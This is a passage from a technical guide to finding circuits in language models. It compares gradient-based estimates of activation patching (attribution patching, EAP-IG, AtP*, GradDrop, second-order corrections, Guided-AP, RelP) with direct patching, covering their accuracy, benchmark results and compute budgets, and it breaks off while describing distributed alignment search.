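These results are compatible because circuit recovery depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change the order, and overestimating an important edge leaves it near the top. Suppose 90 of 100 edges have no effect and score zero. The other ten each have a measured effect of 0.5, and the estimate is correct for nine of them but 6.0 for the tenth. The $R^2$ is only 0.27, but all ten important edges still rank above the rest.

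Underestimates are the errors that damage a search, and $R^2$ doesn't distinguish them from overestimates. Syed and colleagues measured recovery against circuits that people had found by hand, not against the edges with the largest measured effects, so good recovery is only indirect evidence that the scores rank patch effects correctly. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the docstring results further, so it seems worth testing the surviving edges directly.

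### Averaging gradients along a path

Instead of relying on the slope at the start, integrated gradients averages it over the whole path from the old value to the new one. With $K$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat{E}_{\mathrm{IG}}(u) = \delta^{\top}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla f\!\left(u(x_d) + \frac{k - \frac{1}{2}}{K}\,\delta\right).$$

As $K$ grows, this converges to the exact patch effect, since integrating the slope gives the total change. In the failed example above, where $a$ goes from −6 to 2, five steps give 3.55, compared with a true effect of 3.51 and a one-step estimate of 0.08.

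However, each unit now has its own path, and each step along it takes a forward and a backward pass. For a single unit, this takes far more compute than patching it directly. Zhang and Wang put the compute required at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

Practical versions, known as EAP-IG when applied to edges, score many units on a shared path. One version moves the token encodings of the entire prompt from one set of values to the other. Another moves the activations of one layer at a time. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, the approximate totals for GPT-2 small with $K = 5$ are:

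| Method | Passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 |
| Shared path through the token encodings | 2 + 5 × 3 = 17 |
| Shared path for each of 12 layers | 2 + 12 × 5 × 3 = 182 |

When units share a path, they all change together, so adding steps no longer brings a unit's score closer to the effect of patching that unit alone. With a path for each layer, the scores converge to shares of the layer's joint effect. With a path through the token encodings, the scores are best thought of as slopes sampled at several realistic points instead of one. Both versions can avoid a flat starting point, but their scores still need to be verified.

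### Results on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, has a circuit-localisation track that compares such methods. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with values from the counterfactual prompt and calculates the faithfulness

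$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component has its counterfactual value. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives two scores. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so a low value means that the circuits behave like the full model. CPR is the area under the curve, so a high value means that they favour the right answer. It can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against that answer.

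*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for 11 combinations of model and task. The average CMD is 0.075 for plain EAP, 0.068 for EAP-IG through the token encodings, 0.095 for EAP-IG through the activations, and 0.72 for randomly scored edges, so the extra passes gain very little on this measure. On CPR, EAP-IG through the token encodings beats plain EAP in all 11 cases, averaging 1.56 against 0.93. Path averaging therefore seems most useful for finding the edges that push the model towards the right answer.

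The next table gives CPR for three cases in which it was feasible to patch every edge directly, along with the later entries to the shared task.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, token encodings | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
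| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with improved edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Scoring whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Direct patching measures each edge's effect exactly, but it beats EAP-IG through the token encodings only in the first column. The benchmark tests many edges together, and effects measured one at a time don't predict the joint result perfectly. A method's place in this ranking therefore doesn't prove that its patch effects are accurate or inaccurate.

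The best entry averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a trained mask over edges. The edge-selection entry addresses cancellation between prompts by recalculating each edge's score on resampled training data and dropping edges whose sign isn't consistent. Arad and colleagues single it out for its CMD results. It scores 0.02 and 0.01 on the two IOI cases in the table, but 0.45 on one multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1, where plain EAP scores 0.09.

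### Why large units are a poor match

In a notebook on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda compared gradient estimates with measured patch effects. The estimates were good for head outputs, for queries, keys and values, and for every attention and MLP block except the first MLP, but bad for that MLP and the residual stream. The first MLP appears to act as an extension of the token encoding in this model. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly as one token's encoding changes into another's.

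Layer normalisation causes part of the trouble with the residual stream. It rescales the stream to a fixed length before each block and again before the model computes the logits. Making the whole stream 10% longer does not change the rescaled vector, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero, and the estimate omits any part of a patch that lies in that direction. This omission matters little for a single head's output, which is usually small and nearly perpendicular to the stream, but it can matter much more when a patch replaces the entire stream.

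The loss is easy to calculate for a patch at the final position after the last layer. Suppose that the two streams have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, and ignore constant terms in the logits. If the metric is $m_s$ on the source prompt and $m_d$ on the destination prompt, the true effect is $m_s - m_d$, but the estimate is

$$m_s - c\,m_d.$$

For the IOI pair, the true effect is 6.54 and the estimate is $3.34 + 3.20c$. With $c = 0.5$, the estimate is 4.94, which is 24% too low. It includes the full effect of adding the new stream but only part of the effect of removing the old one. Nanda had expected patches this late in the model to work almost perfectly. The suggested fix is to treat the rescaling factor as a constant during the backward pass, which makes the estimate exact in this simple case. Kramár and colleagues think the fix would probably help with residual-stream patches,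 but they didn't test it on that kind of patch.

They generally advise using gradients for small, numerous units such as neurons and heads, and ordinary patching for whole layers or windows of layers. Their own experiments support only the advice about small units, since they didn't test whole layers or windows of layers. For those, they rely on the argument that larger changes are less linear.

Nanda also expects estimates to be worse for units separated from the metric by many nonlinear steps. In a deep model, one option is to replace the logit difference with a metric closer to the unit, such as how much a later head attends to a particular token.

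### The cost of verified recall

With verification, overestimates waste some runs but don't make the result wrong. Underestimates are worse, because the experimenter may stop before patching the underestimated unit. Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to make the estimates and then patch units from the highest score to the lowest until the $K$ units with the largest true effects have all been patched. With a perfect ranking, $K$ patches would be enough.

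In the earlier comparison with group methods, attribution patching needed by far the fewest passes on Pythia-12B, both for neurons on a factual prompt about cities and countries and for the parts of attention heads on an IOI prompt. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text, where a patch brings in many irrelevant differences. This is encouraging for behaviours that lack a closely matched pair of prompts. The metric was the log probability of the correct token, which is less favourable to a linear estimate than the logit difference.

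Finding all of the top $K$ units is a strict test, since a single bad underestimate can determine the cost. If 99 of the top 100 units are within the first 150 places and the last is in place 5,000, full recall takes 5,000 patches and 99% recall takes 150. When Kramár and colleagues lowered the target to 90%, the remaining false negatives turned out to be a small minority of the important units. (They also developed corrections to the gradients that find some of these units earlier.)

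### The break-even point

Per prompt pair, a sweep takes $N + 2$ passes, while estimating all effects and verifying the top $V$ takes $4 + V$. The two are equal when

$$N = V + 2.$$

The estimate takes so little compute that whether it saves any overall depends almost entirely on how many units need verifying. If a sweep can restart from stored values, each patch takes less compute and the break-even point rises to $N = V + 2/r$, where $r$ is the fraction of a full pass that a patched run takes. On the IOI pair, $r$ is about a tenth, so the estimate saves compute once there are more than 20 units beyond those to be verified.

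The table uses the simpler formula, with plausible values of $V$.

| Units | $N$ | $V$ | Sweep | Estimate and verify | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks, GPT-2 small | 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | none |
| Heads, GPT-2 small | 144 | 20 | 146 | 24 | 6 times |
| Heads at one position, GPT-2 small | 2,160 | 50 | 2,162 | 54 | 40 times |
| Heads at one position, Granite 4.1 8B | 19,200 | 100 | 19,202 | 104 | 185 times |
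| Neurons at one position, Granite 4.1 8B | 7,680,000 | 1,000 | 7,680,002 | 1,004 | 7,600 times |

For a dozen layers, a direct sweep is the better choice because it takes no more compute and avoids the large changes that gradients handle badly. Sweeping all 144 heads of GPT-2 small is also quick enough that an estimate hardly seems worth the risk. For heads at single positions in a larger model, and for neurons and edges in almost any model, gradients should replace the sweep. Over 100 prompt pairs, the gradient estimate in the last row takes about 4 minutes on the GPU assumed earlier, compared with 21 days for the sweep. Gradients can also replace the descent. In the worked budget for GPT-2 small, the descent took 108 patches and left most heads untested, while estimating and verifying takes 54 passes and scores all 2,160 head-position units.

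The right value of $V$ depends on whether the experimenter wants a list of important units or an accurate effect for every unit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 of them per layer. With a budget of about 256 patches per layer, verifying the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Reducing the total error across a layer to 1% of the total effect took more patches on two of the three tasks:

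| Task | Patches per layer | Share of the layer's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 32 | 0.2% |
| IOI | 2,416 | 17% |
| Factual completion | 5,664 | 40% |

On factual completion, getting accurate numbers for every neuron therefore reduced patching by only a factor of about 2.5 compared with a full sweep. An experimenter won't know in advance which kind of task they have. A practical way to choose $V$ for a ranked list is to verify in batches and stop once several consecutive batches contain no effect above $\theta$, the smallest effect worth finding. This still misses any important unit that the gradients ranked far down the list.

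## Finding and correcting the errors of gradient estimates

Verification takes one run per prompt pair to remove an overestimated unit (a false positive), but it may never reach an underestimated one (a false negative). In a search over GPT-2 small's 2,160 head-position units, 50 false positives add 50 runs. A single important unit ranked 1,500th takes 1,500 runs to reach, about 70% of a full sweep, and nothing in the ranking shows that it is there. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on the causes of false negatives and didn't measure how common false positives are. They found two main causes and a repair for each. They call plain attribution patching AtP and the version with both repairs AtP\*.

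### Saturated attention

The first cause is saturation, as in the earlier example of an attention score that rises from −6 to 2. It affects queries and keys because they act through the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. In Pythia-12B, on a factual prompt about cities and countries, Kramár and colleagues found many severe false negatives among queries and keys. Patching many of these units changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation.

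The repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, let $w$ be the weights its head gives to each token, and let $w'$ be the weights it would give with the query from the source prompt and the keys unchanged. The repaired estimate is

$$\hat{E}(u) = (w' - w)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}.$$

In the example, everything after the softmax is linear, so the repaired estimate equals the true effect of 3.51. The plain gradient gave 0.08.

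For all queries together, this takes about as much work as the model's ordinary attention computation. Keys are harder because each one affects the weights at every later position. Recomputing a full softmax for each combination of key and query takes time proportional to $T^3$. But changing one key changes only one score per query. If that score rises by $\Delta$ and the token's weight was $w_t$, the new weight $w_t'$ satisfies

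$$\log\frac{w_t'}{1-w_t'} = \log\frac{w_t}{1-w_t} + \Delta,$$

and every other weight changes by the same factor, $(1-w_t')/(1-w_t)$. This shortcut reduces the time to $T^2$, the same as for ordinary attention. Repairing all queries and keys takes less than two forward passes, so the estimate for a prompt pair goes from about four passes to at most six.

### Effects that cancel along different paths

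A unit can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. When these effects have opposite signs, a modest error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a unit in layer 3 raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.5 through layer 9, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient estimate is right for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 30%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

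GradDrop, the second repair, disturbs the cancellation on purpose. It runs one backward pass per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

$$\hat{E}_{\mathrm{GD}}(u) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{E}_{\ell}(u)\big|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the unit's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, dropping layer 9 gives 2.0 for the unit above, dropping layer 3 gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.05 each. The average is 2.5 / 11, or about 0.23, which is still too low but more than four times the plain estimate. In a 40-layer model, the same unit would score only 3.9 / 39 = 0.10, because more passes leave its estimate unchanged.

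This takes $L$ extra backward passes, or $(L+1)/2$ if the software reuses the gradients above the dropped layer, which don't change. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the smaller figure is equivalent to 13 forward passes for GPT-2 small and 41 for Granite 4.1 8B. That is many more than the four passes of the plain estimate, but far fewer than a sweep over neurons needs.

The evidence that GradDrop works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. On the cities prompt, it greatly improved the ranks of the three worst false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

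Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair. Over many pairs, they recommend only the query-key repair for attention units and plain gradients for neurons, because the cancellation that the other repair corrects tends to depend on the prompt and matters less after averaging. They mostly tested noising. On IOI, the AtP\* ranking was noticeably worse for denoising, and they have no satisfactory explanation. Anyone searching by denoising should therefore expect to verify more units.

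### A bound on the units that remain

Even with both repairs, an important unit may rank low on the list. A statistical test using the random sets from the Subsampling method described earlier can put an upper bound on such a unit's effect without the need to patch every unit.

1. Set aside the units with the highest estimates, which the experimenter will verify directly.
2. Patch many random sets of the remaining units.
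3. For each unit, calculate the Subsampling score, which is the difference in average effect between sets with and without the unit, and the standard error of that difference.
4. Test the hypothesis that the unit's true effect is at least $\theta$, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of sets to have different spreads.
5. Find the smallest $\theta$ for which the test rejects this hypothesis for every unit.

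This $\theta$ is an upper bound, at the chosen confidence level, on the effect of any unit outside the top group. The experimenter doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because they claim success only if every test rejects.

To estimate the bound roughly, suppose each set contains each unit with probability 0.01, the sets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and the experimenter runs 10,000 sets. Each unit then appears in about 100 sets, so its difference has a standard error of 0.05 logits. If none of the 2,160 head-position units had an effect, the largest difference would still be about 3.6 standard errors by chance. At 99% confidence, the bound adds another 2.4 standard errors, for a total of about 0.3 logits. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

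For one prompt pair in GPT-2 small, this test is a poor use of compute, since a complete sweep takes only 2,162 passes. But the number of runs hardly depends on the number of units. With the same noise, the bound would be about 0.4 for Granite's 7.68 million neuron-position units. The number of runs also doesn't grow directly with the number of prompt pairs, which is true of Subsampling itself as well. On a set of many prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that the test took much less compute than verifying the top 1,024 units on every pair.

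The bound assumes that the effects of units in a set roughly add up. In a model with millions of neurons, even a 1% sample overwrites tens of thousands of them at once, so this assumption needs checking. One way to check it is to repeat some of the runs with smaller sets and see whether the average effect shrinks in proportion to their size.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang start from the size of the errors instead of from particular failures. They restore the quadratic term that attribution patching leaves out:

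$$\hat{E}_2(u) = \nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

Writing out the matrix $H$ would take far too much memory, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$. To get it, the software computes the gradient in a way that it can differentiate again, multiplies the gradient by $\delta$, and runs a second backward pass on the result. The size of the new term relative to the plain estimate serves as a *reliability score*:

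$$R(u) = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{E}(u)|}.$$

A score near 0 means the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate.

A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path from the old activation to the new one into $K$ steps and correct each step separately. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. The next table shows the results of both versions on the attention example from the previous section.

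| Patch changes $a$ from | Plain estimate | One correction | Five steps | Actual effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| −6 to 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 3.68 | 3.51 | 4.0 |
| 2 to −6 | −3.36 | −13.6 | −3.63 | −3.51 | 3.0 |

The score correctly marks the second estimate as unreliable, but one correction barely improves it, because the curve is so flat at −6 that its curvature is small too. In the third row, the correction turns a good estimate into one that is almost four times too large. Five steps work in all three cases.

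The same pattern appears in real models. The next table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, the model completes a year so that it is later than one already given.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
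| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The factual results are puzzling because integrated gradients along a head's own path should converge to the exact patch effect, yet with ten steps the error was still 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B. Either ten steps were far too few, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

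Estimation errors can push an important head far down the ranking. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small has a measured effect on IOI of 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads, but its plain estimate of 0.174 ranks it 27th. Someone who took the top 26 heads by the plain estimate, to match the size of the known circuit, would miss it. The second-order estimate of 0.404 ranks it 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 marks the plain estimate as suspect. However, an experimenter who verified the top 30 heads by the plain estimate would have found it without the second-order estimate or the reliability score.

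The score is moderately good at detecting bad estimates in general. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the units, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged units had errors that large.

### Where the curvature is

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched unit, and that earlier fixes fail because they address only the nonlinearity nearest to the unit. The first claim is convincing for attention heads. A head's output goes straight into the residual stream, so any curvature has to come from later layers.

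For neurons, most of the error in the plain gradient estimate seems to come from the activation function. A neuron's true effect is the same whether the patch comes before or after this function, yet in Pythia-410M the estimate's median error was 35.2% for values before it and 4.3% for values after it. Second-order correction reduced the error before the function only to 11.7%, so using the values after the function was more accurate, and it takes no extra compute. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function, 15.6% before it with the correction, and 6.2% after it.

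The argument against local repairs also relies on a test that corrected neurons using only the second derivative of the activation function, which produced errors above 750%. But the chain rule multiplies that derivative by the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, and the formula given for the correction omits this factor, so the test provides little evidence about how well a proper local correction would work.

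It is even less informative about AtP\*, because the query-key repair recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating its curvature, and GradDrop acts on later layers. Zhang and Wang omit AtP\* from their main comparison because it works on different units. Kramár and colleagues scored queries, keys, values and outputs at single positions, and ranked them instead of measuring the size of the errors. An appendix compares the methods on attention heads in Pythia-410M, with errors of 4.4% for plain gradients, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for one second-order correction. But Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP\* themselves, and their version of GradDrop suppresses gradients through components whose activation region changes instead of dropping each layer in turn. They list it as needing no more compute than a plain estimate. So the two diagnoses have not been tested on the same units, and both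 may well be right, since a saturated softmax is one source of the curvature that the second-order term describes.

### What the reliability score costs

Zhang and Wang propose to screen all units with gradients, flag those with a high reliability score, and correct only the flagged ones. They report that this captured 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute on GPT-2 small. But the score contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which is the correction itself. Once an experimenter has computed the score for a unit, correcting the estimate takes one addition, so flagging first saves nothing unless scoring all units at once takes little compute.

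It would be cheap if one product could serve every unit, and an appendix to their paper says that it can, in two backward passes per prompt. (The main comparison counts two backward passes per head.) But multiplying $H$ by the changes of all units together gives, for unit $i$,

$$\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

The formula should include only the first term, because the other terms describe how unit $i$ would interact with every other unit if the experimenter patched them all at once.

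Giving each unit's change a random sign and averaging over many products makes the unwanted terms cancel on average but leaves noise. Zhang and colleagues found that on IOI in Qwen3-8B, the noise in one such product was typically 5.8 times the wanted term when they included 32 heads, and 77 times when they included all 1,152. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of products, so with all heads included, reducing it to the size of the wanted term would take about 6,000 products, more than the 1,152 needed to give each head its own.

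An exact score therefore needs at least one second-order backward pass per unit, so the compute again grows with the number of units. Directly patching a unit takes one forward pass and gives the true effect. Zhang and colleagues timed both on Qwen3-8B and found that one second-order pass took about as long as 15 direct patches. If an experimenter can run the patched model, patching a suspect unit is therefore faster and more accurate than correcting its estimate. The second-order analysis is more useful for explaining where gradient estimates are inaccurate than for planning a search.

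### Learning the errors from a few measurements

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, uses each direct patch to replace one gradient estimate with a measured effect and to calculate how far off the estimate was. If many units have similar errors, a few measurements can correct the estimates for the rest.

For the MLP neurons of one layer on one prompt, the method works as follows.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect from gradients.
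2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of the estimate, divide the list into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons drawn at random from each.
3. Subtract the estimate from the measured effect for each of these 64 neurons, and take the median of the differences.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest.
5. Add the median to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.

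This works because the errors within a layer often have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of them did in about half of the combinations of prompt and layer. With 256 measurements among 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion, compared with using the same computing time to verify more of the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

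The next table compares methods on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. Error is the total absolute error across a layer divided by the total absolute effect. The selective methods each corrected or measured 256 neurons.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Plain gradients, then verification | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP\*, then verification | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One second-order correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
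| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. AtP\* made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because its query-key repair doesn't apply to neurons.

Guided-AP's correction helps when estimating the total effect of a layer or the effects of thousands of weak neurons, where an error of 0.001 logits per neuron adds up to 14 logits across the layer. It can't move an important neuron up from the bottom of the list, because it adds the same small number to every unmeasured estimate. This leaves their order unchanged, except for neurons whose effects are so close to zero that the shift changes their sign. Ordinary verification and Guided-AP both found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

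Step 2 needs a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. An experimenter who has already verified the top-ranked neurons therefore can't reuse those measurements to correct the estimates for the lower-ranked ones.

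### Reusing errors across prompts

A second version of Guided-AP learns each unit's typical error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 measurements of attention heads over 50 calibration prompts, then used them to correct each head's estimated average effect over 100 new prompts, without patching on the new ones. The table shows how the error of these averages changed relative to plain gradients.

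| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | +5% | +52% |

The improvements on subject-verb agreement were too uncertain to count as established. On IOI, the correction made the results worse, probably because of selection again. The method measured the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, so it measured a given head mostly on prompts where that head's estimate was unusually large. The head's error may differ on other prompts. A correction improves a head's average estimate only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large.

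The learned errors can also determine which heads to verify on new prompts. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, with 16 verified heads per prompt, this lowered the error by 12% compared with using the same total compute to verify more of the largest estimates. But it raised the error by 29% for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B and by 18% to 20% for factual completion. These figures assume an analysis of 10,000 prompts, which spreads out the compute used for calibration. For 100 prompts, verifying more heads did better in every comparison, and for 1,000 prompts, it did better in 108 of 120 and worse in none. Few circuit studies use close to 10,000 prompts, so most of them have little reason to use this version.

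### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, leaves out the extra measurements and changes how the gradient passes through the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, borrow the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The score is still the change in activation multiplied by a vector from one backward pass, so the method needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching. During the backward pass, though, RelP treats some quantities as constants:

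- In layer normalisation, it holds the rescaling factor fixed.
- An activation function such as GELU has the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed, so the function becomes a multiplication by a constant.
- Where the MLP multiplies two numbers together, as in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, it passes half of the usual gradient back to each.

Nanda suggested the first rule as a fix for patches to the residual stream, but Kramár and colleagues did not test it there. It seems to help. On 100 IOI prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from plain gradients and from RelP with measured patch effects for the residual stream, the attention blocks' outputs and the MLPs' outputs. The table gives the correlations for plain gradients first, then for RelP.

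| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better than plain gradients in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where plain gradients were already very accurate. The largest gains were for the units where plain gradients did worst, including GPT-2 small's first MLP. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP was better than plain gradients but still not good.

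As with the $R^2$ values earlier, a few greatly overestimated units can greatly lower a correlation without affecting a search much. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't measure how many patches it takes to find all the important units by following a RelP ranking, so it is unclear how much verification RelP saves.

RelP doesn't fix saturation either. Suppose a patch moves a neuron's input from −3 to 3, which raises the output of GELU by 3.00. The plain gradient estimates −0.07, and RelP estimates 0.01 because $\Phi(-3)$ is almost zero. The experiments also used the ordinary gradient for the attention softmax, although there is a rule that holds attention weights fixed. That rule can't score queries and keys, because they affect the output only through those weights. The query-key repair is the better choice for those units.

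### Dividing a fixed budget

Screening takes little compute, so improving it should come before verifying more units. Most of the compute budget should then go to verification, with some reserved to check for units that the screening missed. The steps below assume that the metric comes from a single forward pass.

1. Decide whether the search has to produce a list of important units or an accurate effect for every unit, and set $\theta$, the smallest effect worth finding.
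2. Screen every prompt pair with gradients. For MLP neurons, use the values after the activation function. For queries and keys, add the softmax repair. With only a few prompt pairs, add GradDrop. For whole blocks or the residual stream, sweep directly if the prompts are short, and try RelP if they are long.
3. Patch the top of the list on about a tenth of the prompt pairs, drop the units with clearly small effects, and patch the others on the remaining pairs.
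4. Patch random sets of the unverified units and calculate the bound. If it is above $\theta$, patch the units responsible directly. If their effects turn out to be small, the noise is too high, and only more random sets will lower the bound. (After such a follow-up, the confidence level applies to each remaining unit separately, not to all of them jointly.)
5. Correct the unmeasured estimates only if the goal is an accurate effect for every unit. Use an eighth to a quarter of the measurements for a representative sample, and the rest for the largest estimates.

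As an example, take the 48,000 queries, keys, values and outputs at single positions in Granite 4.1 8B, with 100 prompt pairs of 15 tokens.

| Stage | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients with the query-key repair | 100 × 6 | 600 |
| Top 1,000 units on 10 pairs | 1,000 × 10 | 10,000 |
| Best 200 units on the other 90 pairs | 200 × 90 | 18,000 |
| Random sets for the bound | 10,000 | 10,000 |
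| Total | | 38,600 |
| Full sweep | 100 × 48,002 | 4,800,200 |

The search takes 0.8% of the passes of a full sweep, or about a minute and a half instead of 3.2 hours on the GPU assumed earlier. Adding GradDrop on every pair would take another 4,100 passes, which is feasible but would probably help little with so many pairs. With the noise assumed above, the 10,000 random sets would give a bound of about a third of a logit. If $\theta$ is 0.1, that bound is too loose to show whether the search has missed anything, and lowering it to 0.1 would take more than ten times as many sets. It would then make more sense to verify further down the list and accept a weaker guarantee.

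Estimating every neuron's effect accurately takes far more compute. At 256 measurements per layer, Guided-AP would need 10,240 passes per prompt pair for Granite's 40 layers, or about a million for 100 pairs. Restricting it to the three layers that matter most would reduce the total for 100 pairs to 76,800.

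## Searching for subspaces inside a chosen site

The searches described so far choose from a finite list of units. Once a search has narrowed to one site, such as the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token, the vector there may still carry several features, and separating them requires patching a subspace. No sweep can cover every subspace, so an experimenter has to either train one for the behaviour being studied or take candidate directions from an already trained decomposition.

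### Overwriting part of a vector

Let $h_s$ and $h_d$ be the site's activations on the source and destination prompts, and let $P$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. The patched activation is

$$h_d + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_d).$$

The subspace takes its value from the source prompt, and everything perpendicular to it keeps its destination value. For a single direction $v$, the patched vector is $h_d + (v^{\top}h_s - v^{\top}h_d)\,v$. If the subspace's dimension $k$ equals the full dimension of the vector, the result is an ordinary patch.

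Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the point with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

$$h = x_1\,(0.94,\ 0.34) + x_2\,(-0.34,\ 0.94),$$

and it answers yes if the units sum to more than 1.8. Take the destination input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing only the first input's value should turn the answer to yes. Overwriting the first hidden unit gives a sum of 1.54, and overwriting the second gives 0.94, so neither works. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives 1.88. Overwriting both units also works for this pair, but with (1, 0) as the source it would bring in the wrong second input as well and give a no. The direction still gives a yes.

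### Training the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such directions from examples.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with an intermediate variable. For IOI, the variable could be whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause.
2. Collect prompt pairs, and use the program to work out the counterfactual answer for each one, meaning the answer it would give on the destination prompt if the variable had its value from the source prompt.
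3. Freeze the model, choose a site and a size $k$, and start from a random rotation matrix $R$.
4. For each pair, multiply both activations by $R$, copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to destination, rotate back, and let the run continue.
5. Measure the cross-entropy between the model's output and the counterfactual answer, adjust $R$ by gradient descent, and return to step 4.
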